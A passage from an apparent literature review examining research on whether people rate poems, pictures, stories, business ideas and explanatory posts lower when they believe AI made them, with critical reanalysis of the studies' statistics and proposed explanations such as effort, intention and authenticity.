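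These are tiny amounts on a scale from 0 to 10. ChatGPT led people working alone by 1.88 points on creativity, and it stayed well ahead among the raters who were looking out for AI. Bohren and colleagues put this down to the raters' poor guessing, but the arithmetic suggests that the guessing hardly mattered. Even if raters had spotted every ChatGPT text and suspected no human one, a penalty of 0.113 would have left nearly all of the lead intact. (Raters who were certain might of course be harsher than raters who were guessing.)

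The subtraction removes a text's general quality but not an individual rater's taste. A rater who disliked a text that others enjoyed may have guessed "AI" for that reason. The experiment randomised whether raters heard about AI, which could in principle help separate the two explanations. Raters guessed "AI" for roughly 44% of the texts, so if suspicion lowered a text's rating by 0.113 points and nothing else changed, hearing about AI should have lowered the average rating by about 0.05. If the guesses only followed the ratings, the average should not have changed. It fell by 0.02, with a margin of error of about ±0.14, which is consistent with both explanations.

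### Favourite pictures

Chen and colleagues used a far larger set of guesses, from a 2024 survey by the blogger Scott Alexander. He posted 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 by AI, and asked readers to say which were which and then name a favourite. Of the 9,152 respondents who named a favourite and had judged its source, 76.6% had called it human. Only 54.6% of the people who preferred another picture called those same pictures human.

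Some of that difference might come from people who call nearly everything human, or from pictures that look human-made to everyone. Chen and colleagues allowed for both with *fixed effects*, which are separate adjustments for how readily each respondent answers "human" and how often people in general call each picture human. Suppose 60% of people call a certain picture human, and one respondent says "human" 5 percentage points more often than average. The expected chance that this respondent calls that picture human is then about 65%. People called their favourite picture human 22.1 percentage points more often than expected after these adjustments.

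The figure was almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8) and human-made ones (22.4), so people were not just recognising good human art and liking it. It was above zero for each of the 50 pictures. Hardly anyone took the AI picture *Ancient Gate* for human work, but even there, 22% of the people who liked it best thought a human had made it, compared with 9% of everyone else.

Familiarity with famous paintings does not explain the link, which was just as strong (22.6 points) among the 4,704 people who had seen none of the pictures before. A taste for a whole style explains little of it. When Chen and colleagues compared each favourite only with pictures that the same people tended to call human, the figure was still 19 to 20 points. The link was about as strong among respondents who said they had mainly checked for small errors, such as badly drawn hands (23.4 points), as among those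 who said they had judged good or creative art to be human (23.8). However, Alexander had screened out AI pictures with obvious defects, which made the test hard for people who relied on errors.

Liking a picture was slightly misleading evidence that a human had made it, because AI had made 55.6% of the favourites, compared with 52.2% of the other pictures the same people judged. Respondents were about 21 points more accurate than usual on human-made favourites and about 21 points less accurate on AI-made ones.

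If believing that a person made a picture makes it more enjoyable, the link between people's favourites and their guesses about who made them should be strongest among those who dislike AI art. The link was 24.8 points among people with the lowest opinion of AI art and 16.6 among those with the highest, which fits that prediction. In the first group, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those who did believed a person had made it. In the second, 60% chose an AI-made favourite, and 56% of those who did believed a person had made it. But the link was still two-thirds as large among AI art's greatest admirers, who have less obvious reason to enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it. They may still value human work for its own sake, which the survey did not ask about.

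Respondents named their favourite only after guessing whether a human or AI had made each of the 50 pictures. They could have chosen from the ones they had already judged human, and that alone would link the guess to the preference. They were also volunteers from one blog's readership, so the size of the link may differ among other people.

### Poems rated before the guess

The poetry experiment in Porter and Machery (2024), *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, reversed the order. One group of 230 people, told nothing about the authors, rated each of ten poems on fourteen qualities before saying whether a person or an AI had written it. When rating how good each poem was, they gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 out of 7 and the human poems 4.18.

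In this set, poems with higher ratings were more likely to be by AI, but readers treated a high rating as a sign of a human author. In Chen and colleagues' reanalysis, each extra point for quality was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point higher chance that the reader would answer "human", with little difference between AI poems (11.7) and human poems (11.4). Readers called 61% of the AI poems human, compared with 55% of the poems by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky.

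Porter and Machery suggest that readers' reactions to the poems shape their guesses about the author. In their explanation, non-experts find the simpler AI poems easier to understand and so prefer them, and then mistake the complexity of the human poems for machine incoherence. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, is much more critical of the AI poems. He may be right about their merit, but Porter and Machery's explanation requires only that readers liked them.

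Two other groups in the experiment were told who had written the poems, so Chen and colleagues could compare guessing with being told. Readers who guessed for themselves rated poems they thought human-written 0.89 points higher than poems they thought AI-written, after adjustment for the reader and the poem. Readers told that a named poet had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than readers told that an AI program had.

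The 0.89-point gap between poems guessed human and poems guessed AI may not come entirely from the guess, since the invented reader who did not care about authorship still produced a gap of 0.8. The 0.81-point label effect may also overstate the effect of believing that a human wrote the poem, because the human label carried a famous poet's reputation. Chen and colleagues' results imply that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the label effect is about d = 0.5, twice the 0.24 that Raj and colleagues found when the human author was usually an unknown study participant. An effect of 0.24 would be about 0.4 points here, less than half of the 0.89-point gap. This rough calculation suggests that much of the gap comes from something other than the belief, although the texts and readers differed between the two sets of experiments and people may trust their own guess more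 than a label.

Asking for the rating first does not settle the direction either. The consent page said the study was about perceptions of authorship in poetry, so readers could have been wondering about the author from the first line. Chamberlain and colleagues tested the effect of order directly in an earlier experiment, which Chen and colleagues describe. They randomly assigned 65 people either to rate the attractiveness of 60 images first or to sort them into computer-generated and man-made first. Participants gave lower ratings to the images they thought a computer had made, and the order of the tasks made no difference. This rules out an effect that appears only after people state a guess, but not one that begins with a private suspicion.

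### Research abstracts

Scientific writing gives a less clear picture. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed abstracts of machine-learning papers to 69 people who knew the field. Some abstracts were the originals, from 2019 to 2022. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, had rewritten others or written them from scratch using the full paper. Thirty-three of the readers had to guess which kind they were seeing. They were right for 35 of 98 abstracts, about what chance would give with three options. These are their average ratings, on a scale from −2 to +2, grouped by what they guessed:

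| | Guessed AI-written (10 abstracts) | Guessed human-written (45) | Guessed human-written, AI-edited (43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Clarity | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Engagement | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Conciseness | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

Readers rated abstracts they believed were human-written reliably above the neutral point of zero on everything except trust. They rated abstracts they believed were AI-written reliably above zero only on clarity and comprehensiveness. Akpinar and colleagues interpret this as a preference for human authorship that extends to engagement and conciseness but not to trust.

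The table gives that interpretation little support. Each test compared an average with zero, not with the average in the next column. Readers guessed "AI-written" only ten times, so an average engagement score of 0.43 for those abstracts was not significantly different from zero, while 0.51 across 45 abstracts was. The abstracts guessed to be AI-written scored slightly higher on clarity and trust. Ten guesses were too few to establish a penalty or rule one out.

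The readers' comments are better evidence of which came first. One reader admired an abstract that Llama had written as the work of "a well educated researcher". Another blamed a language model for "unnecessarily complicated phrases" in an original abstract. Both seem to have judged the writing first and guessed the author from its quality, a possibility that Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge for their results as a whole.

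The remaining readers were told how each abstract had really been written. They reported more trust than the guessers in the originals (0.78 against 0.38) and the edited versions (0.83 against 0.28), but hardly any more in the fully AI-written ones (0.54 against 0.51). Akpinar and colleagues suggest that openness about authorship itself builds trust. If so, it mostly helped the abstracts that a person had written or drafted, possibly because the guessers suspected some AI involvement almost everywhere and so gave human work little credit.

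### Four explanations and a test

Chen and colleagues consider four ways that liking a work could become linked to believing a human made it. One is that the belief raises enjoyment, as a label does. Experiments with randomly assigned labels show that this can happen, so people's own guesses probably have the same effect at least sometimes. It is still unclear how much of the link this effect explains.

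Another possibility is that the rating shapes the guess, an inference Chen and colleagues call "beauty is human". People who think art needs a mind that feels and intends may take being moved by a work as a sign that such a mind made it. Some people say they reason this way. Chen and colleagues searched people's written explanations of their guesses for words about beauty, emotion, meaning or creativity. Of the poem explanations that used such words, 90% accompanied a guess of "human", compared with 7% of those that complained of something generic, soulless or boring. But only 8.5% of the poem explanations and 1.7% of the picture explanations used the words of praise, and people's stated reasons may not be their real ones.

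The third possibility is that something else about the work produces both judgements. A viewer who senses a deliberate intention behind a picture may like it more and also think a human made it, without either judgement causing the other. This shared cause can't be unique to human work, because the link between the judgements is equally strong for AI pictures. Fixed effects don't rule out this explanation, because they adjust for how a picture strikes people in general, not how it strikes a particular viewer.

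The last possible explanation is that people want to be consistent. They may feel awkward about both praising a poem and crediting it to a machine, whichever they do first. This would produce a link between the rating and the guess in either order, which is what Chamberlain and colleagues found.

All four could operate at once, and the first two could reinforce each other. To separate them, Chen and colleagues propose changing people's enjoyment while keeping the work the same. Experimenters could, for example, play pleasant music to a random half of the viewers and ask everyone how likely it is that a person made the picture. Some of those who heard the music would also be reminded that it might be affecting their mood. The idea comes from Schwarz and Clore (1983), who found that a bad mood makes people less satisfied with their lives unless someone points out an outside cause for it. The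 reminder should weaken the link between liking and guessing if viewers use their pleasure as evidence of a human artist, but make little difference if the belief creates the pleasure. However, in Schwarz and Clore's work, pointing out a cause did not change the answers of people in a good mood, so a reminder about pleasant music could make little difference under either explanation.

The reminder might also change how closely people look at the picture, or prompt them to reconsider who made it. Chen and colleagues therefore want to include a comparison group that gets an equally engaging message about something else, and to measure enjoyment and belief about the author separately.

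## Why does the supposed author change the judgement of the same work?

Experiments with randomly assigned labels show that beliefs about the author can change how people judge a work, but they don't show why. Researchers have suggested that people look for what a maker meant, reward effort, value authenticity, and defend abilities they think of as human. These explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about who will penalise AI work, which kinds they will penalise, and what would remove the penalty.

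### Intention and mind

People usually assume that whoever made a poem or painting meant something by it. If they think nobody did, they have less reason to look for meaning and may find less. If so, an AI label should lower ratings of how meaningful a work is the most, and ratings of how it looks or sounds the least.

In 1991, psychologists tested this idea with single sentences. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) cites their experiments as evidence that readers use the author to interpret a text. Participants read metaphors ("A family album is like a museum"), literal comparisons ("An art gallery is like a museum") and nonsense ("A tortoise shell is like an art gallery"). Some believed that famous twentieth-century poets had written the sentences, and others that a computer program had assembled them at random from a list of words. People who believed the poets had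 written them found the metaphors and literal comparisons more meaningful. They also recognised the metaphors as meaningful more quickly and came up with more interpretations.

People took longer to reject the nonsense sentences when they thought a poet, rather than a computer, had written them, presumably because they kept looking for a meaning. A simple preference for poets would explain higher ratings, but it does not so easily explain the extra time.

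However, the computer label described the words as random as well as machine-written, which implied that there was no meaning to find. Readers today know that a language model's sentences usually make sense, and the label "written by ChatGPT" does not suggest otherwise. The poets were also famous, so the comparison includes an effect of reputation. The experiments are good evidence that people search harder for meaning when they expect to find it, but they do not show how much meaning people expect from a modern AI system.

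Results with modern labels fit the prediction fairly well. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed 149 people 30 AI-generated paintings, randomly labelled "human-created" or "AI-created" for each viewer. The human label raised ratings of liking by d = 0.17 and beauty by 0.22, but profundity by 0.47. The largest effect, 0.61, was on how much money the picture was judged to be worth. This probably needs a different explanation, since a viewer who finds an AI picture deeply meaningful may still expect it to sell cheaply.

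The label may also change how evaluators interpret a particular feature of a work. Haverals and Martin had people and AI models compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in many styles, with versions written by GPT-4. They report that evaluators judged identical features in opposite ways depending on the stated author. This could happen if evaluators look for the author's purpose, because an odd phrase looks like a joke if they think somebody intended it and like a mistake if they think nobody did. Marking down AI work by a fixed amount would not produce that pattern.

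An author can only intend something if it has a mind, so Raj and colleagues asked readers in several experiments whether the author understood human feelings and experiences. Readers rated this understanding lower when the writing was labelled as AI-generated. After the researchers adjusted for these ratings statistically, the label no longer reliably affected how appealing readers found the writing. This seems to strongly support the idea that people rate a story lower because its author cannot feel.

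But the penalty remained when people first read the article about AI's impressive emotional abilities. The statistical model used these readers as its baseline, so the reliable penalty it found (p = .001) is the penalty among them alone. This group and each comparison group had about 190 readers per label, so the experiment could easily have missed a reduction in the penalty, but the penalty had clearly not disappeared. Readers may have accepted the article's general claims and still doubted that this particular author had felt anything.

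People may also rate a work lower when its AI author seems to have too much of a mind. Raj and colleagues suggested in a 2023 working paper that first-person AI poems fall into the *uncanny valley*, the unease people feel at something almost human. If so, a more humanlike AI author should get lower ratings. In later experiments in the series, giving the AI a name and a face did not consistently raise or lower ratings. Ratings of eeriness accounted for part of the penalty in several experiments, but never all of it.

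To change how 85 students looked at paintings, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (*Will people embrace AI art?*, 2026) asked some of them to think about the story and emotions in each painting, and the rest to concentrate on technique and detail. The instructions made no measurable difference to what the students attended to, so the planned test failed. But students reported paying more attention to emotion when a painting was labelled as human-made (d = 0.59), and greater attention to emotion went with higher ratings. This fits the idea that people look for emotion in a work more when they think a person made it. However, the students reported their attention after rating each painting, so those who were moved by a painting may have inferred that they had been attending to its emotions.

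### Effort

The *effort heuristic* is the habit of treating the apparent effort behind something as a sign of its quality, especially when quality is hard to judge directly. Most people assume that an AI system makes pictures quickly and effortlessly. If that is why they rate its pictures lower, changing how much effort seems to have gone into them should change the ratings.

Four experiments from 2023, with just over 2,000 participants in Hong Kong and the United States, tested this. Participants rated the creativity of identical works on a five-point scale, believing that either a person or an AI had made them:

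| Work | Participants | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings in an Aboriginal Australian style | 131 | 3.65 | 3.43 |
| Supermarket posters | 303 | 3.86 | 3.83 |
| Ideas for start-up companies | 802 | 3.43 | 3.45 |
| Paintings, with stated effort also varied | 808 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

The AI label lowered ratings of the paintings but not of the posters or the business ideas. Yet participants thought the AI had put much less effort than a person into both the posters (4.11 against 5.32) and the ideas (3.38 against 4.56). Believing that AI puts in less effort is therefore not enough to lower ratings.

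The researchers nevertheless counted the posters and ideas as support for the effort heuristic. The human label raised the posters' perceived effort by 1.21 points, and each point of perceived effort went with 0.25 more points of creativity, which gives an effect through effort of 1.21 × 0.25 ≈ 0.30 points. The total difference was only 0.03, so if effort did have that effect, something else must have favoured the AI by about 0.27 points. Perhaps people are impressed that a machine can design a decent poster at all. Or perhaps the 0.25 is not an effect of effort, because people who like a poster conclude that its designer worked hard, and there was nothing to offset. Todasco and Cesare found the same combination in their short stories, with a large estimated effect through writing time and almost none overall.

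The fourth experiment is much better evidence, because it varied effort directly. Participants were told who had supposedly made each painting and how long it had taken. A longer time raised the average creativity rating from 4.01 to 4.11, by about the same amount for both makers, but the effect of the maker was about four times as large. People rated paintings that a person had supposedly made with little effort 0.33 points higher than paintings that an AI had supposedly made with a lot of effort.

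A rough estimate from these figures is that lower perceived effort explains about two-fifths of the penalty on the paintings. The longer time raised perceived effort by 0.66 points and creativity by 0.10, or about 0.15 points of creativity per point of effort. If the AI label lowers perceived effort by 1.2 points, as it did for the posters and ideas, effort would explain about 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18 points of the 0.43-point penalty. The true share could be much higher or lower, because the experiments measured effort with different questions.

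To make an AI seem hard-working, Zhang and colleagues told 60 students about SuperPainter, a fictional AI that took 30 to 40 minutes to make each picture. The students ranked its effort above an ordinary AI's and below a human artist's. They also rated its paintings above the ordinary AI's for creativity, beauty and delicacy, though they did not like them reliably more. But the students had also read that a company had spent four years and 500 million yuan developing SuperPainter, so they may have thought it more capable as well as more diligent.

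People may also value effort differently depending on who they think made the work. In a second experiment, Bellaiche and colleagues asked 148 people to rate the same 30 pictures on several more qualities. When those other judgements were equal, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with 0.23 more points of liking under the human label, but only 0.11 under the AI label. This difference makes more sense if people admire the sacrifice, since a person who spends a week on a painting gives up a week of their life, than if they treat effort only as a sign of quality, which should be about equally informative for either maker. However, the experiment that varied how long the work was said to have taken found no such difference between makers, and it deserves more weight because it assigned the times at random.

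Watching a work being made may be more persuasive than reading about how it was made. Neuroscience News' *Seeing Is Believing* describes experiments in which people rated identical drawings by a robot as more creative the more they saw of the process and the robot itself. The robot's appearance made little difference. Bellaiche and colleagues mention a similar result from Chamberlain's team, who found that people were less biased against computer-made art if they had seen robots physically making it. A moving arm suggests effort, but it may also suggest skill or purpose, and these experiments do not separate the three explanations.

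### Authenticity

People may also care whether a work is authentic, roughly whether it genuinely expresses its maker and has the history it appears to have. Bellaiche and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred artworks labelled as originals to identical ones labelled as forgeries. A good forgery can take as much skill and effort as the original, so effort alone does not easily explain that preference. On this view, an AI's poem about grief resembles a forgery because it is written as a confession but does not express anyone's grief.

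Raj and colleagues argue that the AI label lowers ratings because it makes writing seem less authentic. Whenever they asked readers how authentic a piece seemed, those who saw the label gave lower ratings, which statistically accounted for most or all of the penalty. This was true for ChatGPT's prose, for the prize-winning human stories, and when the stated author was a person using AI. The main exception was an early experiment in which adjusting for authenticity removed the penalty on quality and enjoyment but only reduced the penalty on creativity.

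Two of the experiments, with 909 and 908 readers, also measured *identity threat*, the feeling that AI challenges one's sense of self. Identity threat did not explain the penalty in either experiment, which counts against the idea that readers are defending themselves. However, most of these readers were presumably not writers and may not have felt that AI writing stories had much to do with their identity.

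The evidence that authenticity explains the change in ratings is weaker than it looks. The experimenters randomly assigned the labels but not readers' views on authenticity, so the link between those views and the ratings is only a correlation. Todasco and Cesare's estimate of the effect of writing time has the same weakness.

An invented example shows how wrong this analysis can be. Suppose an AI label lowers enjoyment of a story by 0.4 points, for reasons unrelated to authenticity. Readers are unsure what makes a story authentic, so they base their authenticity ratings on how much they enjoyed it, with some random error. Those ratings then also fall by 0.4 points. Suppose also that, among readers who saw the same label, each extra point of authenticity goes with 0.8 more points of enjoyment. The analysis then wrongly attributes −0.4 × 0.8 = −0.32 points, or four-fifths of the penalty, to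 authenticity and leaves only −0.08 for everything else.

In the experiment with GPT-4's first-person and third-person prose, the AI label lowered every possible mediator that Raj and colleagues measured. Adjusting for any one of humanness, emotional response, meaningfulness, authenticity or effort removed the penalty. People who dislike a story probably mark it down on nearly everything, since five separate causes can't each explain the whole effect. In a later experiment, adjusting for how much people thought the story was worth also removed the penalty, but that judgement is part of the verdict on the story rather than a cause of it.

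In some experiments, adjusting for how much effort readers thought the author had made even made the AI label appear to raise ratings. This could happen because readers who say that an AI put great effort into a story are probably the ones whom the story impressed. The adjustment then compares these enthusiasts with ordinary readers who say the same about a human author, and the enthusiasts give higher ratings.

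Raj and colleagues prefer authenticity to the other mediators because it gave the most consistent results and was still associated with ratings after they adjusted for all the others they had measured. That is a reasonable way to choose between correlated measures, but readers may take "authentic" to mean roughly "written by a person". If they do, the result shows little more than that people who think a story lacks a human author like it less.

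A better test would vary authenticity while keeping the author human. Experimenters could tell some readers that a widow wrote a poem about losing her husband, and tell others that a greetings-card company paid someone to write the same poem. If authenticity matters, readers should rate the poem lower when they think a hired writer wrote it. The difference between those ratings and the ratings for a supposed AI author would be the part of the AI penalty that authenticity doesn't explain.

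### Threat and human uniqueness

Some people may rate AI work lower because they see creativity as a human ability worth defending, or because they fear for human jobs. If so, the penalty should be larger among people who feel threatened, and larger for good AI work than for bad, since bad work poses little threat.

*Human bias in evaluating AI product creativity* (2024) tested both predictions with products that were high or low in novelty and in usefulness. The AI label lowered creativity ratings only for the highly useful products, and the effect was particularly strong among people who felt more threatened by generative AI. This fits a defensive reaction, because a useful product is a more serious threat. It is less clear why novelty did not matter in the same way, since people who see creativity as uniquely human presumably associate it with originality at least as much as with usefulness.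 People who feel threatened by AI may also expect its work to be better or worse than other people do, which could produce the same result without any defensiveness.

Zhang and colleagues directly varied whether AI seemed to threaten artists' jobs. They asked 120 students to choose the better of two paintings 40 times, where one painting supposedly came from an illustration company's employees and the other from an AI. One group had read that the company wanted the AI to help its artists, and the other that the company might replace artists if the AI did well. The group that read about replacement chose the AI-labelled paintings much less often, with differences from d = 0.48 for beauty to 1.26 for liking.

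These effects are very large, but they may not reflect taste. Students in the second group had reason to think that a vote for the AI would help put people out of work. They could have thought the AI's painting was better and still voted for the employee. But students in the group without the threat also chose the human-labelled paintings more often, so fear of replacement cannot be the whole explanation.

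*Artificial confidence?* (Dolan, 2025) reports another finding, which is difficult to reconcile with threat. In experiments with jokes, poetry, visual art and stories, people felt more confident in their own creative abilities when they believed that AI had made the work they saw. A threatening rival should make people less confident, but they seem to have treated AI as a low standard that they could beat. A person could still feel superior to an AI's poems and worry that employers will prefer those poems because they are cheap.

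General attitudes to AI predict the penalty more consistently. When Zhang and colleagues had 60 students rate 80 paintings, those with more favourable attitudes to AI showed a smaller gap between their ratings of human-labelled and AI-labelled work on creativity, beauty, liking and delicacy. In Bellaiche and colleagues' second experiment, the label also affected liking less among people with more positive attitudes to AI. But a favourable attitude can include high expectations of AI's work as well as a lack of fear, so these results don't isolate the effect of feeling threatened.

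There is less evidence about the belief that only humans can be creative. Bellaiche and colleagues asked participants whether people can develop their creativity or are born with a fixed amount, and neither belief changed the label's effect on liking. But that question was only about people, and someone who believes that anyone can become more creative may still be sure that machines can't be creative at all.

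People who deny that AI can be creative often argue that it only recombines what it learned in training. Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues (*Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, 2025) reply that human creativity also depends on earlier knowledge, and that psychologists train it by getting people to make unusual connections between things they already know. They accept that the processes differ, since an artist's work comes out of a personal and cultural history that an AI lacks. A person can therefore find an AI work as original as a human one and still give it no credit for how it was made.

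### Cases that divide the explanations

The difference between art and practical work is hard to explain with the effort heuristic. The AI label lowered perceived effort by about 1.2 points for both the posters and the business ideas, but it did not lower creativity ratings for either. Zhang and colleagues also found no reliable penalty when 102 students rated possible uses for new materials, such as preserving flowers in clear resin. Their data favoured no label effect by about five to one for usefulness, but by less than two to one for novelty, so a small penalty on novelty remains plausible. Intention and authenticity explain these results more easily, because few people look for self-expression in a practical use for a material. But they do not explain why *Human bias in evaluating AI product creativity* found a penalty on useful products in particular.

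A person who writes with AI still decides what to say and spends time saying it, so readers who care about intention or effort should give that person at least partial credit, but Raj and colleagues' readers gave none. Authenticity could explain this if readers who don't know which sentences are the person's own doubt all of them. However, in Horton and colleagues' experiments with pictures, joint work scored between human and AI work, as we would expect if people cared about intention and effort. Perhaps people expect a writer's words to be the writer's own but are more used to artists working with tools.

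Effort is the only one of these causes that a clean experiment has shown to affect ratings of the same work, and it seems to explain less than half of the penalty on paintings. Intention and authenticity fit more of the pattern, but most of the evidence for them is correlations between judgements that people made at about the same time. They may also not be separate causes, since a reader who thinks nobody meant a poem is unlikely to call it sincere. Threat can probably increase the penalty, but a penalty appears without it.

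### Does the label change what people see?

All of these causes could affect a person's verdict after they have looked at the work. A label might also change how the work looks to them while they are looking at it, which would help explain why Horton and colleagues' participants found the same images less bright when they were labelled as AI-made. Mitrevska and colleagues point out that this difference matters because people can set aside a label that affects only their verdict, but have no way to notice that a label has changed what they see.

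An experiment with real and AI-generated faces measured three brain responses. The first occurs 200 to 350 milliseconds after a picture appears and is associated with detecting a mismatch. It was slightly larger when a face had any label, true or false. The second, at 300 to 500 milliseconds, reflects re-evaluation and was slightly larger under false labels. The third, at 400 to 800 milliseconds, reflects emotional engagement and did not change. Labels also made people look at more points on the picture, for less time at each, but did not change how soon they first looked.

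Mitrevska and colleagues conclude that the label affects the evaluation of a face more than its perception. The evidence is thin because the study had only 30 viewers and the margins of error for both brain responses to labels include zero. The label was also in the corner of the picture, so viewers had to move their eyes to read it, which usually takes about a fifth of a second. The earliest response may therefore be a reaction to a white box on the screen, regardless of the words in it.

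An experiment by Eiserbeck and colleagues suggests that a belief about where a picture came from can sometimes affect the first moments of looking at it, at least when the picture shows a smile. Viewers saw real photographs of faces, described as either authentic or AI-generated. When they believed a smile was AI-generated, their early emotional response to it largely disappeared, and brain activity associated with later evaluation increased. Their responses to angry faces did not change.

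## Are ideas, advice and information also rated lower when credited to AI?

An AI label lowers ratings of some practical content, but not all of it. The supposed author ought to matter less here than for a poem, because readers may care whether anybody felt what a poem describes, but they mostly want a business plan, an advertisement or an answer about heartburn to work. Consistent with this, the AI label did not lower creativity ratings for the supermarket posters and start-up ideas in the experiments on effort. It also makes little or no measurable difference to how far a policy message changes minds, or to how much people trust a text about diet. However, people rate medical advice lower when they think it comes from AI, and labels strongly sway people who have to choose between two texts.

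### Business ideas and advertisements

In *The Crowdless Future?*, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues had evaluators rate human and AI business ideas without telling them where any of the ideas came from. In 2023 they ran an online contest for ideas on the *circular economy*, in which companies reuse materials instead of throwing them away, and received 125 usable entries from around the world. They also used GPT-4 to generate ideas from the same brief, at about four cents and 27 seconds per idea. They then drew 234 ideas at random, 54 by people and 180 by GPT-4, and had 300 American evaluators rate 13 each.

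The evaluators rated the AI ideas higher for financial and environmental value (3.52 against 3.35 on average) and the human ideas slightly higher for novelty (3.50 against 3.39). In some sessions, the researchers told GPT-4 to make each idea different from its earlier ones. The ideas from those sessions averaged 3.47 for novelty, about the same as the human ideas, but people still produced more of the ideas that got the top novelty rating.

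The human lead in novelty may be due to chance. If each idea counts as one observation, the difference in value is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but the difference in novelty is not (p = 0.12). The main statistical models give a much smaller p-value for novelty because they use all 3,900 ratings, but they don't account for the possibility that a different set of 54 human ideas would have been less novel.

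In the contest, the AI ideas led on value by about 5%, so a label effect as large as the 6% penalty that Raj and colleagues found for stories would eliminate that lead. The penalty for business ideas is probably smaller than for stories, given the result for start-up ideas and Bohren and colleagues' experiment, in which suspicion of AI lowered a text's rating by a tenth of a point out of ten.

It is also unclear how to label these ideas accurately. Boussioux and colleagues called them "AI solutions" in their 2023 working paper, but changed this to "human-AI solutions" in the final version, published in 2024, because people had written the prompts that guided GPT-4.

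In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, Zhang and Gosline (2023) told some evaluators the source of the texts they rated. Ten professional writers from a large consulting firm wrote advertisements for products such as an air fryer and messages for campaigns such as one for hand-washing, each in under 100 words. GPT-4 did the same tasks. The writers also wrote texts after seeing GPT-4's version, and GPT-4 wrote texts after seeing a writer's. Each of 1,203 online evaluators rated ten texts produced by just one of these four methods.

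A blind group heard nothing about the authors. A partly informed group heard that the texts came from leading professionals, GPT-4 or a combination, but not who had written the ones in front of them. An informed group also saw the true source of each text. These are the average ratings of satisfaction, from 1 to 7, for texts with a single author (the last column adds the estimated effect of full information to the blind average):

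| Actual author | Blind | Partly informed | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 4.93 | 4.80 | 5.02 |
| GPT-4 | 5.29 | 5.12 | 5.24 |

Compared with the blind group, informed participants were 0.09 points more satisfied with the experts' texts and would pay about 20% more to use them. They were 0.05 points less satisfied with GPT-4's texts, not a reliable difference, and would pay about the same for them. Ratings of texts that combined expert and GPT-4 work did not change reliably either. Zhang and Gosline conclude that people favour humans but do not mark down AI. This preference narrowed GPT-4's lead but did not reverse it.

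The evidence for that premium is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.003 suggests. The 0.09-point rise has a standard error of about 0.03, and it compares two groups of roughly 100 people. For the standard error to be that small, the average ratings of different people would need a standard deviation of only

0.03 / √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.21 points

on a seven-point scale. Raters usually differ far more than that in how generous they are, so the analysis probably treated each person's ten ratings as more independent than they were. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the standard error would be about 0.11. Neither the rise for experts nor the fall for GPT-4 would then be distinguishable from zero, or from each other in size. The rises in willingness to pay and in interest in the products point the same way, but they come from the same people.

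Here too, the effect of naming the author depends on the baseline. Partly informed participants rated both kinds of text lower than blind participants did. Informed participants rated the experts' texts about 0.22 points higher than partly informed participants did, and GPT-4's about 0.12 points higher, so by this comparison naming either author seems to have raised ratings. Zhang and Gosline liken the partly informed group to people reading the news, who know that AI may have written an article but not whether it did. If most readers are now in that position, not naming the author may lower ratings slightly.

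Zhang and Gosline also used this group to argue that the premium does not come from the experts' reputation. Partly informed participants knew that top professionals had written some of the texts, yet they did not give higher ratings. But they did not know which ones, so reputation could still explain some of the premium.

### Explanatory text

In *Man vs. machine*, Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026) used a crossed design with blog posts that explain research on food systems. They recruited 366 people in 11 countries through a policy research institute's mailing lists and social media accounts. More than 80% had at least a master's degree. Each person read one post, which was written by either researchers or GPT-4 and labeled as the work of either researchers or AI. They then rated the post from 0 to 4 on ten qualities, such as clarity and tone.

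With A = 1 for a post that GPT-4 wrote and L = 1 for the AI label, the model behind their results is

rating = b₀ + b₁A + b₂L + b₃AL.

Among posts credited to researchers, those written by GPT-4 scored 5–6% lower than those the researchers wrote (b₁). Labelling a human-written post as AI-written had no significant effect (b₂). The last coefficient, b₃, was positive and slightly larger in magnitude than b₁, so GPT-4's posts did relatively better when they were labelled as AI-written. Correctly labelled human posts had the highest average, correctly labelled AI posts came second, and AI posts credited to researchers came last.

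This pattern differs from the one for stories, where the AI text often did better and the AI label lowered ratings. The evidence for it is also weak, because both b₁ and b₃ were significant only at the 10% level in the main analysis, and one test in ten passes that threshold by chance when there is no effect. The label's effect on an AI-written post is b₂ + b₃, so a positive b₃ alone does not show that disclosure raised the ratings of those posts.

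Keenan and colleagues think that readers dislike being unsure who wrote something, and that disclosure removes the doubt. But the lowest-rated posts were labelled as written by a team of researchers, so this explanation works only if readers disbelieved the label. People who had never used AI seem the least likely to recognize a false label, yet false labels changed their ratings the most. They rated GPT-4's posts about half a point lower when the label credited researchers, and human posts about half a point lower when the label credited AI. Each condition had only about 36 such people, so this may be chance.

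The AI label in this experiment was also mild. It stated that researchers had used AI to generate the post, then reviewed and edited it, and took full responsibility for it. Even readers who distrust an unsupervised chatbot would have little reason to object to this. The lack of a penalty is therefore useful to research institutes as evidence about disclosures of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence about text credited to AI alone.

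By a standard formula, GPT-4's posts were easier to read, at a US school grade of 14.6 compared with 16.9 for the researchers' posts. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a specialist audience may prefer more technical writing, though grade level did not reliably predict ratings. Readers also gave the AI posts lower marks for visual presentation when the label credited researchers, even though all the posts had the same format, so a general impression of a text can apparently affect ratings of qualities that have nothing to do with the author. Neither the actual author nor the label affected whether readers said they would share the post or look up the research.

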